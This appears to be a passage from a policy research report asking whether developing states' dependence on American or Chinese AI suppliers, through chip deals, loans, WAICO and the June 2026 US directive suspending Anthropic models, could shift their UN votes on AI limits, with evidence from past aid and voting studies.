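The best-known deal is the AI partnership that the United States and the UAE announced in May 2025. According to the White House's summary, the UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to America's and to prevent the diversion of American technology. It also promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those planned for the UAE. The summary contains no promise about international limits on AI.

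Washington may still have rewarded the UAE's foreign policy. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) appeared in July beside a headline that the United States had relaxed AI chip curbs for the UAE after its support in the Iran conflict. The headline is weak evidence and doesn't establish that the support led to the change. If it did, this would be an example of a state's political conduct affecting its chip access although no published clause required it.

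Pax Silica, an American-led coalition, asks for a more general commitment. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to connect friendly countries along the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its founding text is a political declaration that does not legally bind its members. Singapore, Qatar, the UAE and India had signed by February 2026. The draft State Department letter against "duplicative initiatives" would be a much stronger demand if the department sent it.

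### Chinese loans and data centres

Chinese state banks often finance what Chinese companies build. In 2021, for example, Senegal opened a national data centre built with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment. The president told ministries to move their data there from foreign servers and presented this as a gain in sovereignty. It was one in that Senegal owned the building and stored its data at home, but the state now owed a Chinese lender for equipment that it would need Huawei's help to maintain.

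Concessional loans from the Export-Import Bank of China are usually tied, meaning that the borrowing government has to use a Chinese contractor and buy at least half of the goods and services from China. The United States programme excludes Chinese companies from a package, while a tied loan reserves the main contract for them. In both cases the buyer can use other suppliers for its other projects.

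*How China Lends* (Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, 2021) provides the best public evidence on the terms of Chinese state loans, drawing on 100 contracts between Chinese state lenders and governments. Many of the contracts require the borrower to keep the terms secret, and sometimes the existence of the loan. Many also let the lender demand early repayment if the borrower makes a major change of law or policy. The collection covers loans of all kinds and predates the rush to build AI data centres, so current AI loans could have different terms.

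Commercial deals are even harder to examine. Huawei and Alibaba compete with Amazon and Microsoft to sell cloud services, and all of these companies rarely publish their contracts with governments. The absence of a published clause about AI votes is therefore only weak evidence that no private one exists. A supplier might also not put such a sensitive request in a contract at all.

China also offers finance through groups of states. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security and economic bloc whose members include China, Russia, India and Pakistan, has agreed to use its network of national banks to support AI investment projects. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, members provide resources "on a voluntary basis". A state therefore cannot count on this money, and it does not have to give anything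 in return.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China's largest diplomatic offer on AI is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 signatories by August, and the Russian business site Klerk later counted 38. Roughly thirty of SESEC's 37 are developing states, including Kenya, Zambia, South Africa, Indonesia and Brazil. No G7 or EU country was among the original 29, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*.

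According to SESEC, WAICO members can expect training and joint research, a service that matches countries that need AI with suppliers, and support for the UN's work on AI. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official at the first WAICO summit, in Beijing, called for something more concrete: fair, affordable and non-discriminatory access to computing power and models. Published accounts of the agreement mention no entitlement to either for members.

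Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviews the agreement article by article. The main duty he describes for members is to pay an annual contribution. The Council, in which all members sit, sets the amounts using the Universal Postal Union's system, which has ten contribution classes and a further one for the least developed countries. The Council can also consider a state's ability to pay. Magliveras describes no duty to buy Chinese technology or to side with China in other organisations.

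WAICO can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals. The Council has to approve each contribution, which must not distort the organisation's purposes. Even so, a Chinese cloud company could in principle help to fund the body that matches developing countries with cloud suppliers. WAICO can earn income from joint projects too, and Magliveras takes this to mean it might sell services to its members.

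If the Council can't reach consensus, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, provided at least two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes would carry a decision. (Magliveras puts the minimum for the original 29 members at 13 votes, but two-thirds of a 20-member quorum rounds up to 14.) Each state appears to have one vote, and Magliveras describes no Chinese veto, so on paper 18 developing states could outvote China. But China has other advantages, because it proposed the organisation, hosts the headquarters and keeps the treaty documents.

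The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. Magliveras worries that a very small WAICO could then take decisions with a single vote in favour. With three members and two present, that could happen only if the second member abstained, since one vote out of two is less than the required two-thirds. Russia accepted the agreement in November 2026, but it is unclear whether two other states have. A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice and pay what it owes.

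One of WAICO's functions does concern regulation. It is meant to "align and coordinate" members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, build consensus on policy, and promote convergence with the UN process. If its Council adopted a common position against a ceiling on model training, members would arrive at the UN with a position already agreed, and any that disagreed would have to say so publicly. But it is unclear from the published accounts whether an outvoted member would have to follow the position, and WAICO has not adopted one on thresholds so far.

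Magliveras thinks WAICO could go further and produce legally binding principles, which the UN would find hard to ignore. This is speculation, because he does not identify an article that would let the Council bind members. SESEC is more cautious. It notes that most members have limited technical capacity, compares WAICO with China's Belt and Road infrastructure scheme, and leaves open whether members will help write the standards or adopt Chinese ones by default. The Business Times column argues that WAICO does not need formal authority to shape how countries use AI. That seems plausible for technical standards but less so for thresholds for catastrophic risk, because training officials and matching buyers with suppliers would have little direct effect on what a frontier developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco may build.

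### The two offers side by side

| | American terms | Chinese terms |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Referrals to federal lenders, with no guarantee | State-bank loans, often tied to Chinese contractors, and voluntary support within the SCO |
| Exclusivity | No Chinese-controlled firms inside a package, but the buyer can use them elsewhere | Chinese contractor for the funded project, with no published ban on American suppliers |
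| Security | Chip licences, checks on customers and limits on serving Chinese companies | Few published conditions |
| Exit | Depends on each contract, and US rules still cover the chips | A year's notice to leave WAICO, but loans remain due |
| Diplomacy | Promises in some trade agreements | Default on some loans if the borrower breaks off relations with China, and a general SCO line on AI rules |

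American conditions are stricter on security, partly because of what each side sells. The United States controls the best chips and wants to keep them from China, so it has to control what happens to them after the sale. China has no equivalent technology to protect in most developing countries, and it can recover a loan through the repayment terms. American conditions are also easier to find, because the Commerce Department has to publish its rules and law firms explain them to clients.

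A Chinese loan may be harder to get out of than an American cloud contract. A government stops paying for an American cloud service once the contract ends, but if it stops using a Chinese-built data centre, it still has years of loan repayments to make, although it owns the data centre.

Both sides publish fewer demands for exclusivity than one might expect, and the membership of Pax Silica and WAICO looks more divided than their terms require. None of the four developing states named above as Pax Silica signatories appears on SESEC's list of WAICO members. This could be a sign of pressure, or those governments may have had closer relations with Washington before they signed. The new chip rule is little evidence that Washington is punishing states for joining WAICO. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are WAICO signatories and now need licences, but so do Singapore and Thailand, which are not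 on SESEC's list. Kenya and South Africa also signed, and the rule does not add them to its list of high-risk countries.

### Promises about a state's diplomacy

The United States has asked most openly for diplomatic commitments in its trade agreements. In the agreement it signed in October 2025, Malaysia promised to align with American export controls and to consult Washington before making a digital trade agreement with another country that would jeopardise essential American interests. It is unclear how far either side has applied these terms since.

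Malaysia came closer to promising a vote when it agreed, in the same agreement, to support a permanent ban at the World Trade Organization on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software. Indonesia promised the same in a joint statement with the United States in July 2025. Indonesia had long defended its right to charge such duties, but changed its position in writing in exchange for lower tariffs.

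The WTO usually decides by consensus, so a single objector can block a decision, and other members have reason to offer it something in return for its agreement. One vote among 193 in the UN General Assembly is worth much less. A supplier would therefore have more reason to ask for a promise about AI limits if a small body, or one that needed consensus, were going to set those limits. Washington could ask for that promise using an existing kind of clause.

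Under the China Development Bank loan contracts in *How China Lends*, a borrower is in default if it breaks off diplomatic relations with China. The most likely reason for such a break would be a decision to recognise Taiwan. Beijing has demanded loyalty on Taiwan for decades, and there is no sign that it cares as much about where other countries would set limits on AI.

The SCO statement is the only one of these texts in which developing states have accepted a common line on international AI regulation. Members are to "consistently uphold a balance between development and security", to coordinate their governance rules and, according to GMT8 Press (2025), to support the UN's core role in decisions on AI. India, whose AI industry runs mostly on American chips, has accepted this language as a member of the SCO, which China helped to found. The wording would constrain India very little, because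 a government could vote for a strict threshold or against every threshold and still claim to be balancing development and security.

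## By what routes could a supplier move a state's vote?

Neither supplier has published terms that mention votes on AI limits, so any influence over those votes would have to work another way. There are six main possibilities. A supplier could openly threaten or pay a government, or the government could hold back without being threatened. Adopting AI could change what the government wants, and relying on the supplier's experts could change what it believes about the risks. A treaty signed for other reasons could limit its later choices. Finally, like-minded states might get the deals first, in which case they would vote with the supplier anyway and their dependence would not affect their votes.

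No documented case found so far shows any of these routes changing a vote on AI limits. The evidence that a supplier state can cut off access to AI is much better, and most of it comes from the American directive of June 2026.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only days earlier. Fable 5 was for the public, and its guardrails passed certain cyber security and biology questions to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was more powerful and available only to selected partners. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had access to it and used it to look for software flaws in services such as power, water and health care. India is the only developing state the article names.

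On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to its models for foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national in or outside the United States, including the company's own employees, and the department did not detail its security concern. Within hours, Anthropic switched off the two models affected for everybody, but its older models kept working. The department did not publish the letter, as Tech Policy Press points out, so outsiders know its scope and reasons mostly second-hand.

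The legal basis was uncertain too. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably relied on export regulations that let it impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had ever enforced export controls on access to an AI model. When a foreigner uses a model over the internet, the model stays on the developer's servers, and American export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of online software. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access.

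The controls lasted eighteen days. On 26 June the department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future ones. Neither side explained what it had changed technically, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

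The G7 leaders met in France three days after the directive. On his way there, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, wanted democracies to have unrestricted access to advanced models so they could protect critical infrastructure. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access, but did not agree on one at the summit.

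In India, a senior official said the government would raise the US curbs on Anthropic's models through diplomatic channels, according to Das and Aryan's *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (2026). The founder of the software company Zoho wanted Indian organisations to use smaller Indian and Chinese open-source models instead, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026) reports. In South Africa, the start-up Siglia lost 275 software bots over a weekend, according to TechCentral's *The US just showed it can switch off our AI*, which warns that the US could drive the Global South towards China.

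However, the Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled* points out that few institutions anywhere had come to depend on two models that were only days old, and that the order was not aimed at Africa, whose governments read about it in the news the following Monday. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, so the main quarrel may well have been domestic.

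The directive shows how quickly the US government can cut off a frontier model, even for its allies. It shows very little about votes, because no published account mentions a demand on any foreign government, and French, Kenyan and American users all lost access regardless of what their diplomats had done at the UN.

It was also poorly suited to punishing any one state. But a company can refuse customers by country much more easily than by nationality, and several American AI companies already do not sell to China. A targeted cut-off is therefore more practical than the June episode suggests, although no government is known to have used one over a UN vote.

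### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this kind of power "weaponized interdependence" in a 2019 article, and Woodward and Rogoyski apply their theory to the directive. Global networks often grow up around a few hubs because it is efficient for everyone to use the same ones. A government with legal authority over a hub can use it against others by cutting them off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or by monitoring what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect.

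The usual example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment instructions between banks. The US Treasury obtained SWIFT records after the September 2001 attacks, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European and American pressure. In AI, the hubs are a few models and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the June directive as a chokepoint closing.

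The panopticon effect could also matter for votes, though there is no evidence that a supplier has used it this way. If a foreign ministry keeps its files with an American or Chinese cloud company, that company's government might be able to read the ministry's instructions to its diplomats before a vote. It would then know whether that state was wavering and worth lobbying.

Farrell and Newman explain where a supplier's power comes from, but a government that fears a cut-off still has to decide how to vote.

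### Threats, payments and caution

In the simplest case, an American or Chinese official tells a government what it will lose or gain depending on how it votes. The trusted-partners scheme is an example of a possible reward, since American officials would presumably have a large say in who qualified. Reports of the talks describe the purpose as better cyber defence and don't mention votes.

A supplier can easily enforce such a bargain when the vote is recorded because it can check how the state voted. If threats or payments work, states should switch sides on the few resolutions that the supplier cares about most, shortly before the vote, and sometimes against what their own delegates said in the debate. States that defied a threat should lose licences or loans afterwards. These punishments may be rare because the supplier never has to carry out a threat that works, so a researcher who looks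 only for punishments will miss the threats that succeeded.

A government can also give way without hearing a threat, through the unspoken influence that the World Bank describes. For example, someone in Kenya's foreign ministry might remember the June directive, notice that a chip licence is pending, and tell the country's delegate to abstain.

The G7 perhaps offered a hint of this. European governments had just lost access to two models without warning, but The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported that they planned to avoid the feud between Trump and Anthropic and lobby for trusted-partner status. Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. However, Carney and the French president, Emmanuel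 Macron, publicly voiced concerns, and all these governments are much richer than most developing states.

Caution should lead states to abstain, miss votes or decline to co-sponsor more often than to vote for the supplier's side, because those are the easiest ways to avoid giving offence. It should be strongest in the states with the most to lose, whether or not the supplier lobbies them, and it should grow after a shock. If governments took the June directive as a warning, those that rely on American models should have become more careful about opposing Washington after 12 June 2026, while Burundi, which uses very little AI, should not have changed.

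This would be a messy test. Caution would move governments' votes toward Washington, but the directive also gave them a reason to support international rules that protect their access to AI, which would move their votes away from it.

### Economic interests

Adopting AI can change what a government wants. A strict limit on releasing advanced models would cost every business that had planned to use them, and the government would face lower tax revenue and fewer jobs. In early June, India's largest IT services company, Tata Consultancy Services, announced a partnership with Anthropic that included 50,000 licences for its staff. Such a company would have good reason to lobby the Indian government against a limit that kept the next model off the market.

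For ordinary users, the June directive resembled such a ceiling on a small scale, since the best models disappeared and the older ones kept working. An executive at an Indian cyber-security company told Das and Aryan that losing the models would force Indian firms back to older tools, and that fixing software flaws would again take weeks rather than hours. He had a commercial interest, and the controls ended too soon to test his claim. But a government deciding how to vote on a limit would hear many similar arguments.

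If states vote according to their own interests, their opposition to strict limits should rise gradually as they use more frontier AI, and should persist even if the supplier changes its position. If Washington proposed a ceiling on model training, for example, a state that feared Washington would vote for it, while a state protecting its own AI users would vote against it. The second state should also feel free to oppose Washington on resolutions that don't hurt its businesses, such as the appointment of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

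It is hard to say how much of this is supplier influence. A country with its own frontier developer would have at least as much reason to want loose limits, so the cause is partly that a country uses AI, not that it buys it from abroad. Heavy use can also make a government want stricter limits, because a country that runs its banks and power grid on software has more to lose from a model that is good at hacking them.

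### Information and expertise

A government may also follow its supplier because it has no better source of information about the danger. In June, the two sides gave very different accounts of what was wrong with Fable 5. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government (Amazon, according to press reports) had found a way round the model's safeguards, which made it usable as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Tech Policy Press mentions a third account, from a single source, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

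The British government had its own AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A Zambian ministry without evaluators would have had to decide which American account to believe. If that ministry later had to vote on limits on AI models' cyberattack capabilities, it would probably rely on the officials or companies that had briefed it.

This kind of reliance should matter most for technical details, such as where to set a threshold or which tests decide whether a model has crossed it. It should matter less for questions that any diplomat can judge, such as which countries get seats on a committee. Dependent states will probably repeat the supplier's arguments in debates and change their positions when the supplier does. On 12 June the US government treated Fable 5 as too dangerous for foreigners, and by 30 June it had approved the model, so a government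 that simply followed its advice would have changed its position twice in three weeks. States with their own evaluators should be harder to sway.

### Treaty clauses

A treaty can narrow a state's options years before anyone drafts an AI limit. Malaysia and Indonesia have already promised Washington to support a permanent ban on some customs duties at the World Trade Organization. An AI clause might commit a state to oppose "unjustified restrictions" on digital services. Five years later, the supplier could consider a ceiling on model releases to be such a restriction, even if nobody had catastrophic risk in mind when they signed.

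In this case the state's position should change when it signs the agreement or when the agreement takes effect. The change should affect only the subjects the agreement covers, and it should outlast a change of government. The state may even cite the clause when it explains its vote, since admitting an obligation is easier than admitting fear. Some of the effect would not appear in the voting record, because a state might keep its promise by staying out of the negotiations.

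A government can still break a clause when it votes, but it will then face tariffs or lost access and look less reliable to its other partners.

### Selection

In the last route, a state votes with its supplier without being influenced by it. American officials would probably admit friendly governments to a trusted-partners scheme first. A few years later, a researcher would find that states with access to the best American models voted with Washington more often than other states did. The finding would be correct, but it would not show how access had affected their votes.

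Suppose states with access side with Washington in 70 per cent of votes and states without it in 40 per cent. If the first group already voted that way before getting access, the whole 30-point difference is selection. If it sided with Washington in 64 per cent of votes before getting access, and the other group did not change, at most six points are influence. Even those six points might not be influence, because a new president who likes Washington might change the country's votes and sign a chip deal in the same year. Researchers who study foreign aid and UN votes have the same problem.

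Selection can also hide influence. If American export packages go mainly to undecided governments, as the Commerce Department prefers, the buyers may vote with Washington less often than its long-standing partners do, even if every deal moved them closer to Washington. Simply comparing the two groups' votes would then suggest that the deals had failed.

### When is it worth breaking with a supplier?

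Threats and caution both leave the government with a gamble, which a simple rule can describe. Suppose a government would like to vote against its supplier. It does so when

e + p·g > q·D

where:

- e is the value of taking a stand, for example in the eyes of its voters or neighbours.
- p is the chance that its vote decides the outcome.
- g is what it gains if its side wins.
- q is the chance that the supplier retaliates.
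- D is the damage if the supplier does.

The table illustrates the rule with invented numbers, not estimates for any real state. The values e = 2, g = 100 and D = 50 are the same throughout.

| Type of vote | p | q | e + p·g | q·D | Does it break with the supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic resolution | 0.001 | 0.02 | 2.1 | 1 | Yes |
| Binding limit, serious risk of retaliation | 0.05 | 0.3 | 7 | 15 | No |
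| Binding limit, retaliation stays rare | 0.05 | 0.02 | 7 | 1 | Yes |
| Binding limit, vote more likely to decide | 0.2 | 0.3 | 22 | 15 | Yes |

In the second row, the same government opposes its supplier on the symbolic resolution and gives way on the binding limit. Its views are the same in both cases, but the supplier has much more reason to punish it over a limit that would bind American or Chinese companies. A long record of independent General Assembly votes would therefore be weak evidence that a state would act independently on a catastrophic threshold.

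The third row shows the case where q stays low. With these numbers, the government votes freely on a binding limit whenever it thinks the chance of retaliation is below 14 per cent (7 divided by 50). If retaliation is that unlikely, and governments know it, threats and caution have little effect on votes even when dependence is severe. The supplier could still get the vote by the other routes. For example, if adopting AI reduced the government's gain from a strict limit from 100 to 40, the left-hand side would fall from 7 to 4 and the break-even chance of retaliation from 14 to 8 per cent.

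There are good reasons to think q could stay low. Macron argued at the G7 that nobody would buy American AI if it could be shut off at any moment. CEPA, a Washington think tank, thinks the June ban did lasting damage to the United States' reputation as a supplier and that European and Asian customers are already looking elsewhere. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* expects that some countries may turn to Chinese AI for the same reason. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

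But these arguments are mostly about losing big customers or provoking rivals. Burundi can't build satellites, and an American cloud company would hardly notice losing it as a customer. Burundi uses so little AI, though, that D is close to zero. The states most at risk are probably those in between, which use enough AI to suffer from a cut-off but don't buy enough to make the supplier hesitate.

A supplier can also retaliate quietly by delaying a chip licence application. This is easy to do, and the government that applied may never be sure of the reason. But a delay does less harm than a cut-off. If D were only 10, the government in the second row would still oppose its supplier unless it thought retaliation was more than 70 per cent likely.

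In the last row, the government is willing to accept a serious risk of retaliation because its vote matters more. A vote could matter more in a small negotiating body, or if a group of states voted together. The Atlantic Council argues that African governments get poor terms for access to AI models because they negotiate with Washington and the AI companies one at a time. The same logic might apply to votes, since a supplier would find it much harder to punish fifty customers than one.

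The rule assumes that the government wants the outcome its supplier opposes. A government that cares little about catastrophic risk has an e and a g near zero, and it may vote with its supplier even when there is no chance of retaliation.

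## Have aid, loans and threats moved states' votes before?

Aid has probably changed some votes at the United Nations, but fewer than the sums involved would suggest. The United States gives developing states more aid while they sit on the Security Council, and fear of losing American aid seems to affect some votes in the General Assembly. Yet the poorest recipients, which have the most to lose, oppose Washington most often, and dozens of states resisted open American threats over the International Criminal Court. The evidence on Chinese trade and aid is weaker and partly contradictory. None of this research is about AI, so it can support premise 3, that dependence on a supplier changes votes on AI limits, only by analogy.

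### Aid to Security Council members

Ten of the fifteen seats on the Security Council rotate among states that serve two years and cannot stand again immediately. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) used this rotation to estimate how much extra aid a seat brings. They compared each developing country's aid in its Council years with its aid in other years, using US aid from 1946 to 2001 and UN aid from 1960 to 2001. Because this compares each country with itself, a long-standing friendship with Washington cannot explain a difference between the two.

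On average, US aid to a country rose by 59 per cent, or about $16 million a year, when the country joined the UN Security Council. UN aid rose by 8 per cent, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The rise in US aid was nearly 170 per cent in the years when the *New York Times* wrote most about the Council, and close to zero in the years when it wrote least. Countries campaign for seats years in advance and cannot know whether they will serve during a war, so this difference is hard to explain except by the value of their votes. Aid also rose in the year a country was elected and fell back after its term, which would be unexpected if the country had simply drawn attention to its needs.

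The size of the effect is less certain. The calculation uses logarithms, which exaggerate a move from no aid to a little aid. When Kuziemko and Werker left out the years in which a country received nothing, the rise in the busiest years shrank to about 40 per cent, and aid fell in the quietest years.

The study also measures how much aid Washington gave, but not what it got in return. Kuziemko and Werker acknowledge this, and add that diplomats usually know the result before they call a vote, which may be why most resolutions pass unanimously. One index of voting power gives each rotating member less than 0.2 per cent of the total, against 19.6 per cent for each permanent member, so Washington may have been paying for the appearance of broad support. It has also punished members, as when Yemen lost US aid after voting against authorising force against Iraq in 1990.

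Later work suggests that the form of payment depends on the recipient. The Journal of Politics blog's *Governments use international organizations to hide contentious foreign policies* reports that only US allies received extra bilateral aid of this kind. The researchers suspected that Washington used the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to pay less friendly states, because voters might object to direct payments.

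Trade favours may go to yet another group of countries. *The Geoeconomics of Imports* finds that US imports from newly elected Council members rise, mainly from swing countries, which face lower duties and win more federal contracts. Countries with larger increases also voted and spoke more like the United States, but Washington might have favoured countries that were already moving towards it. Trade resembles AI supply more than aid does, because private companies do the buying and selling.

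### American aid and General Assembly votes

General Assembly votes matter less than Security Council votes, but far more states cast them. Since the mid-1980s, US law has required the State Department to identify votes important to American interests and report how each country voted. Aid officials are supposed to take this record into account, and Carter and Stone (2014) write in *Democracy and Multilateralism* that "buying votes is official policy."

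Early research on whether the policy worked was split about evenly. Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2006), in *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?*, suspected that earlier researchers had missed the effect by combining all kinds of aid. They examined 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and found that general budget support and untied grants moved votes towards the United States. They found no comparable pattern for the other G7 donors. Budget support goes straight into a government's accounts, so ministers can spend it on their own priorities. Tied aid, like China's tied loans, limits what they can buy, which by one estimate makes it worth 13 to 23 per cent less to the recipient.

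Even so, the selection problem remains, because friendly votes may have brought in the aid. According to Carter and Stone, the published version of the study deals with part of this problem by using an instrumental variable, which changes a country's aid but should affect its votes only through that aid. The method depends on that assumption, which researchers can never fully test. Dreher and colleagues describe an earlier study of 188 countries from 1970 to 2002 that found no robust link between G7 bilateral aid and votes, although countries with IMF and World Bank support did vote with the G7 more often.

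Carter and Stone took a different approach. Their data cover 14,337 votes by 136 aid recipients on resolutions that the State Department had called important, with aid measured from 1985 to 2001. They model each vote as a two-step game:

1. The recipient votes with or against the United States.
2. The United States decides whether to cut the aid of a country that opposed it, or to raise the aid of a country that agreed.

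The model first estimates how likely Washington is to respond to each type of country, then how far governments take that into account when they vote. Aid counts as cut or raised only if it falls outside the 95 per cent range of a forecast based on past aid and current commitments. The table shows the estimates for a recipient that is typical apart from its political system.

| US position on the resolution | Recipient | Chance of a sharp aid cut if it opposes the US | Chance of a sharp aid rise if it agrees | Chance that it votes with the US |
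|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Strict autocracy | 2.8% | 3.2% | 7.1% |
| No | Mixed regime | 4.7% | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| No | Democracy | 7.8% | 13.7% | 9.7% |
| Yes | Strict autocracy | 6.1% | 2.5% | 88.2% |
| Yes | Mixed regime | 10.1% | 5.4% | 96.3% |
| Yes | Democracy | 16.1% | 11.1% | 99.4% |

Democracies supported the United States on 41 per cent of important votes and other states on 29 per cent. Carter and Stone think this gap is mostly due to pressure rather than shared values. If democracies agreed with Washington, they should also have backed it when it voted no and was nearly alone, but they did so less often than mixed regimes, even though they were more likely to be rewarded for it. They backed it almost without exception when it voted yes, which is when opposing it was most likely to lose them aid.

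Right-leaning governments provide a useful check on whether fear of punishment affects votes. Washington was about half as likely to punish them for opposing it, and the poorer democracies among them opposed its "yes" votes much more often, though there is little reason to expect the right to be less sympathetic to American policy. Carter and Stone's model, in which governments anticipate what Washington might do about aid, also fitted the votes of democracies clearly better than a version in which governments ignore this.

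This is the most careful attempt in the research on General Assembly votes to separate influence from like-mindedness, but its numbers are open to doubt. If its forecasts are well calibrated, about 2.5 per cent of cases will fall below the 95 per cent range by chance. Only 4.6 per cent of votes against the United States preceded a "punishment", so a good part of the cuts it counts as punishment could be noise.

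Some of the cuts also had other causes. Carter and Stone use the example of Pakistan, which the United States punished in six of its eleven democratic years and rewarded in three. But the United States stopped most aid to Pakistan in October 1990 under a law about nuclear weapons, not UN votes.

Almost a quarter of the important votes were on human rights. Autocrats have their own reasons to vote against resolutions condemning repression, which could explain part of the gap between autocracies and democracies on "yes" votes without any threat. Chiou, Hug and Høyland (2019), in *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly*, replicated earlier work and concluded that some findings probably came from a badly specified model. Their paper was an incomplete draft, so it is more a reason for caution than a refutation.

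When the United States voted no, a country with an income of $1,000 a head sided with it an estimated 7.5 per cent of the time, compared with 23.7 per cent for a country with $12,000. The poorer country was about twice as likely to lose aid for its opposition, yet it sided with Washington less often, probably because it disagreed more strongly with American policy. This matters for AI dependence because vulnerability is a poor guide to how a state votes unless one also knows what it wants.

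### Measuring what a state wants

Most researchers use states' votes to estimate what they want. The simplest method is to count how often two countries vote the same way, but this count can change when the agenda does. If a state agrees with the United States on everything except Israel, and two of ten resolutions concern Israel one year and six of ten the next, its agreement falls from 80 to 40 per cent although its opinions haven't changed.

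Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, replaced the count with an estimated ideal point for each state in each year from 1946 to 2012. An ideal point is the outcome a state would choose if it decided alone, placed on a scale. Their scale runs from opposition to the US-led liberal order to support for it. In simplified form, the model gives each state a score on each resolution:

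z = β·θ + error

θ is the state's ideal point that year, and β is how sharply the resolution divides states along the scale. Each resolution has two cut-points. On a resolution that the United States opposes, a state scoring below the lower cut-point votes yes, a state between the two abstains, and a state above the higher one votes no. With β = 1 and cut-points at −0.5 and 0.5, a state at −1 will usually vote yes and a state at 0 will usually abstain.

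The General Assembly votes repeatedly on some nearly identical resolutions. The model gives these repeats the same cut-points, so researchers can distinguish a change in a state's position from a change in the agenda.

This solves the agenda problem but not the problem of influence, because ideal points are estimated from votes that may already reflect pressure. If Washington threatened the state at −1 until it abstained on everything, the model would place it near 0, as if its preferences had changed. Carter and Stone make this objection to using UN votes as a direct measure of preferences.

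A single scale may also be wrong for AI. *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting* (Bailey and Voeten, 2018) examines whether the votes need a second dimension. A state could be close to the United States on the liberal order and still want a much stricter limit on model training, so its general voting record would be a poor baseline for its views on catastrophic thresholds.

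Votes also change for reasons largely unrelated to preferences or pressure. According to *Why do state change positions in the United Nations General Assembly?*, small and poor states often lack the staff to form a position on every subject, so they abstain or stay away, then shift as they work out what matters to them. The study also finds that states dependent on aid vote less consistently. Since a state can be both poor and dependent on aid, it is hard to know which caused a particular change. Staff shortages could easily cause similar shifts on AI, a technical subject on which many foreign ministries have few specialists, and these would again be hard to separate from the effects of aid.

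Absences are also hard to interpret. Carter and Stone leave them out, although some states may stay away out of caution. Other absences are involuntary, because members that fall far enough behind on their UN dues can lose their vote.

### Trade with China and Chinese aid

Kreps and Flores-Macías (2013) found that the more African and Latin American countries traded with China between 1992 and 2006, the closer they tended to move to its foreign policy. Strüver (2012), in *What Friends Are Made Of*, compared votes in the General Assembly with a wider set of ties to China. Aid and arms sales seemed to help China buy support, but states whose pattern of social and political globalisation was similar to China's also voted more like it, so part of the agreement may reflect like-mindedness.

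Carmody, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2019), in *Power Plays and Balancing Acts*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about trade. Using General Assembly votes and speeches from its annual debate, they found that African states that traded more with China moved closer to American positions, except on human rights. One possible reason is that a government with a strong Chinese partner also tries to stay on good terms with Washington. Another is that the two studies measure foreign policy differently.

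These studies disagree on the direction of the effect, not just its size, so they don't show whether more trade with China would bring a typical African state's general voting record closer to Beijing's or Washington's. Human rights votes look different, perhaps because China cares more about them and developing states have less to lose by agreeing with it.

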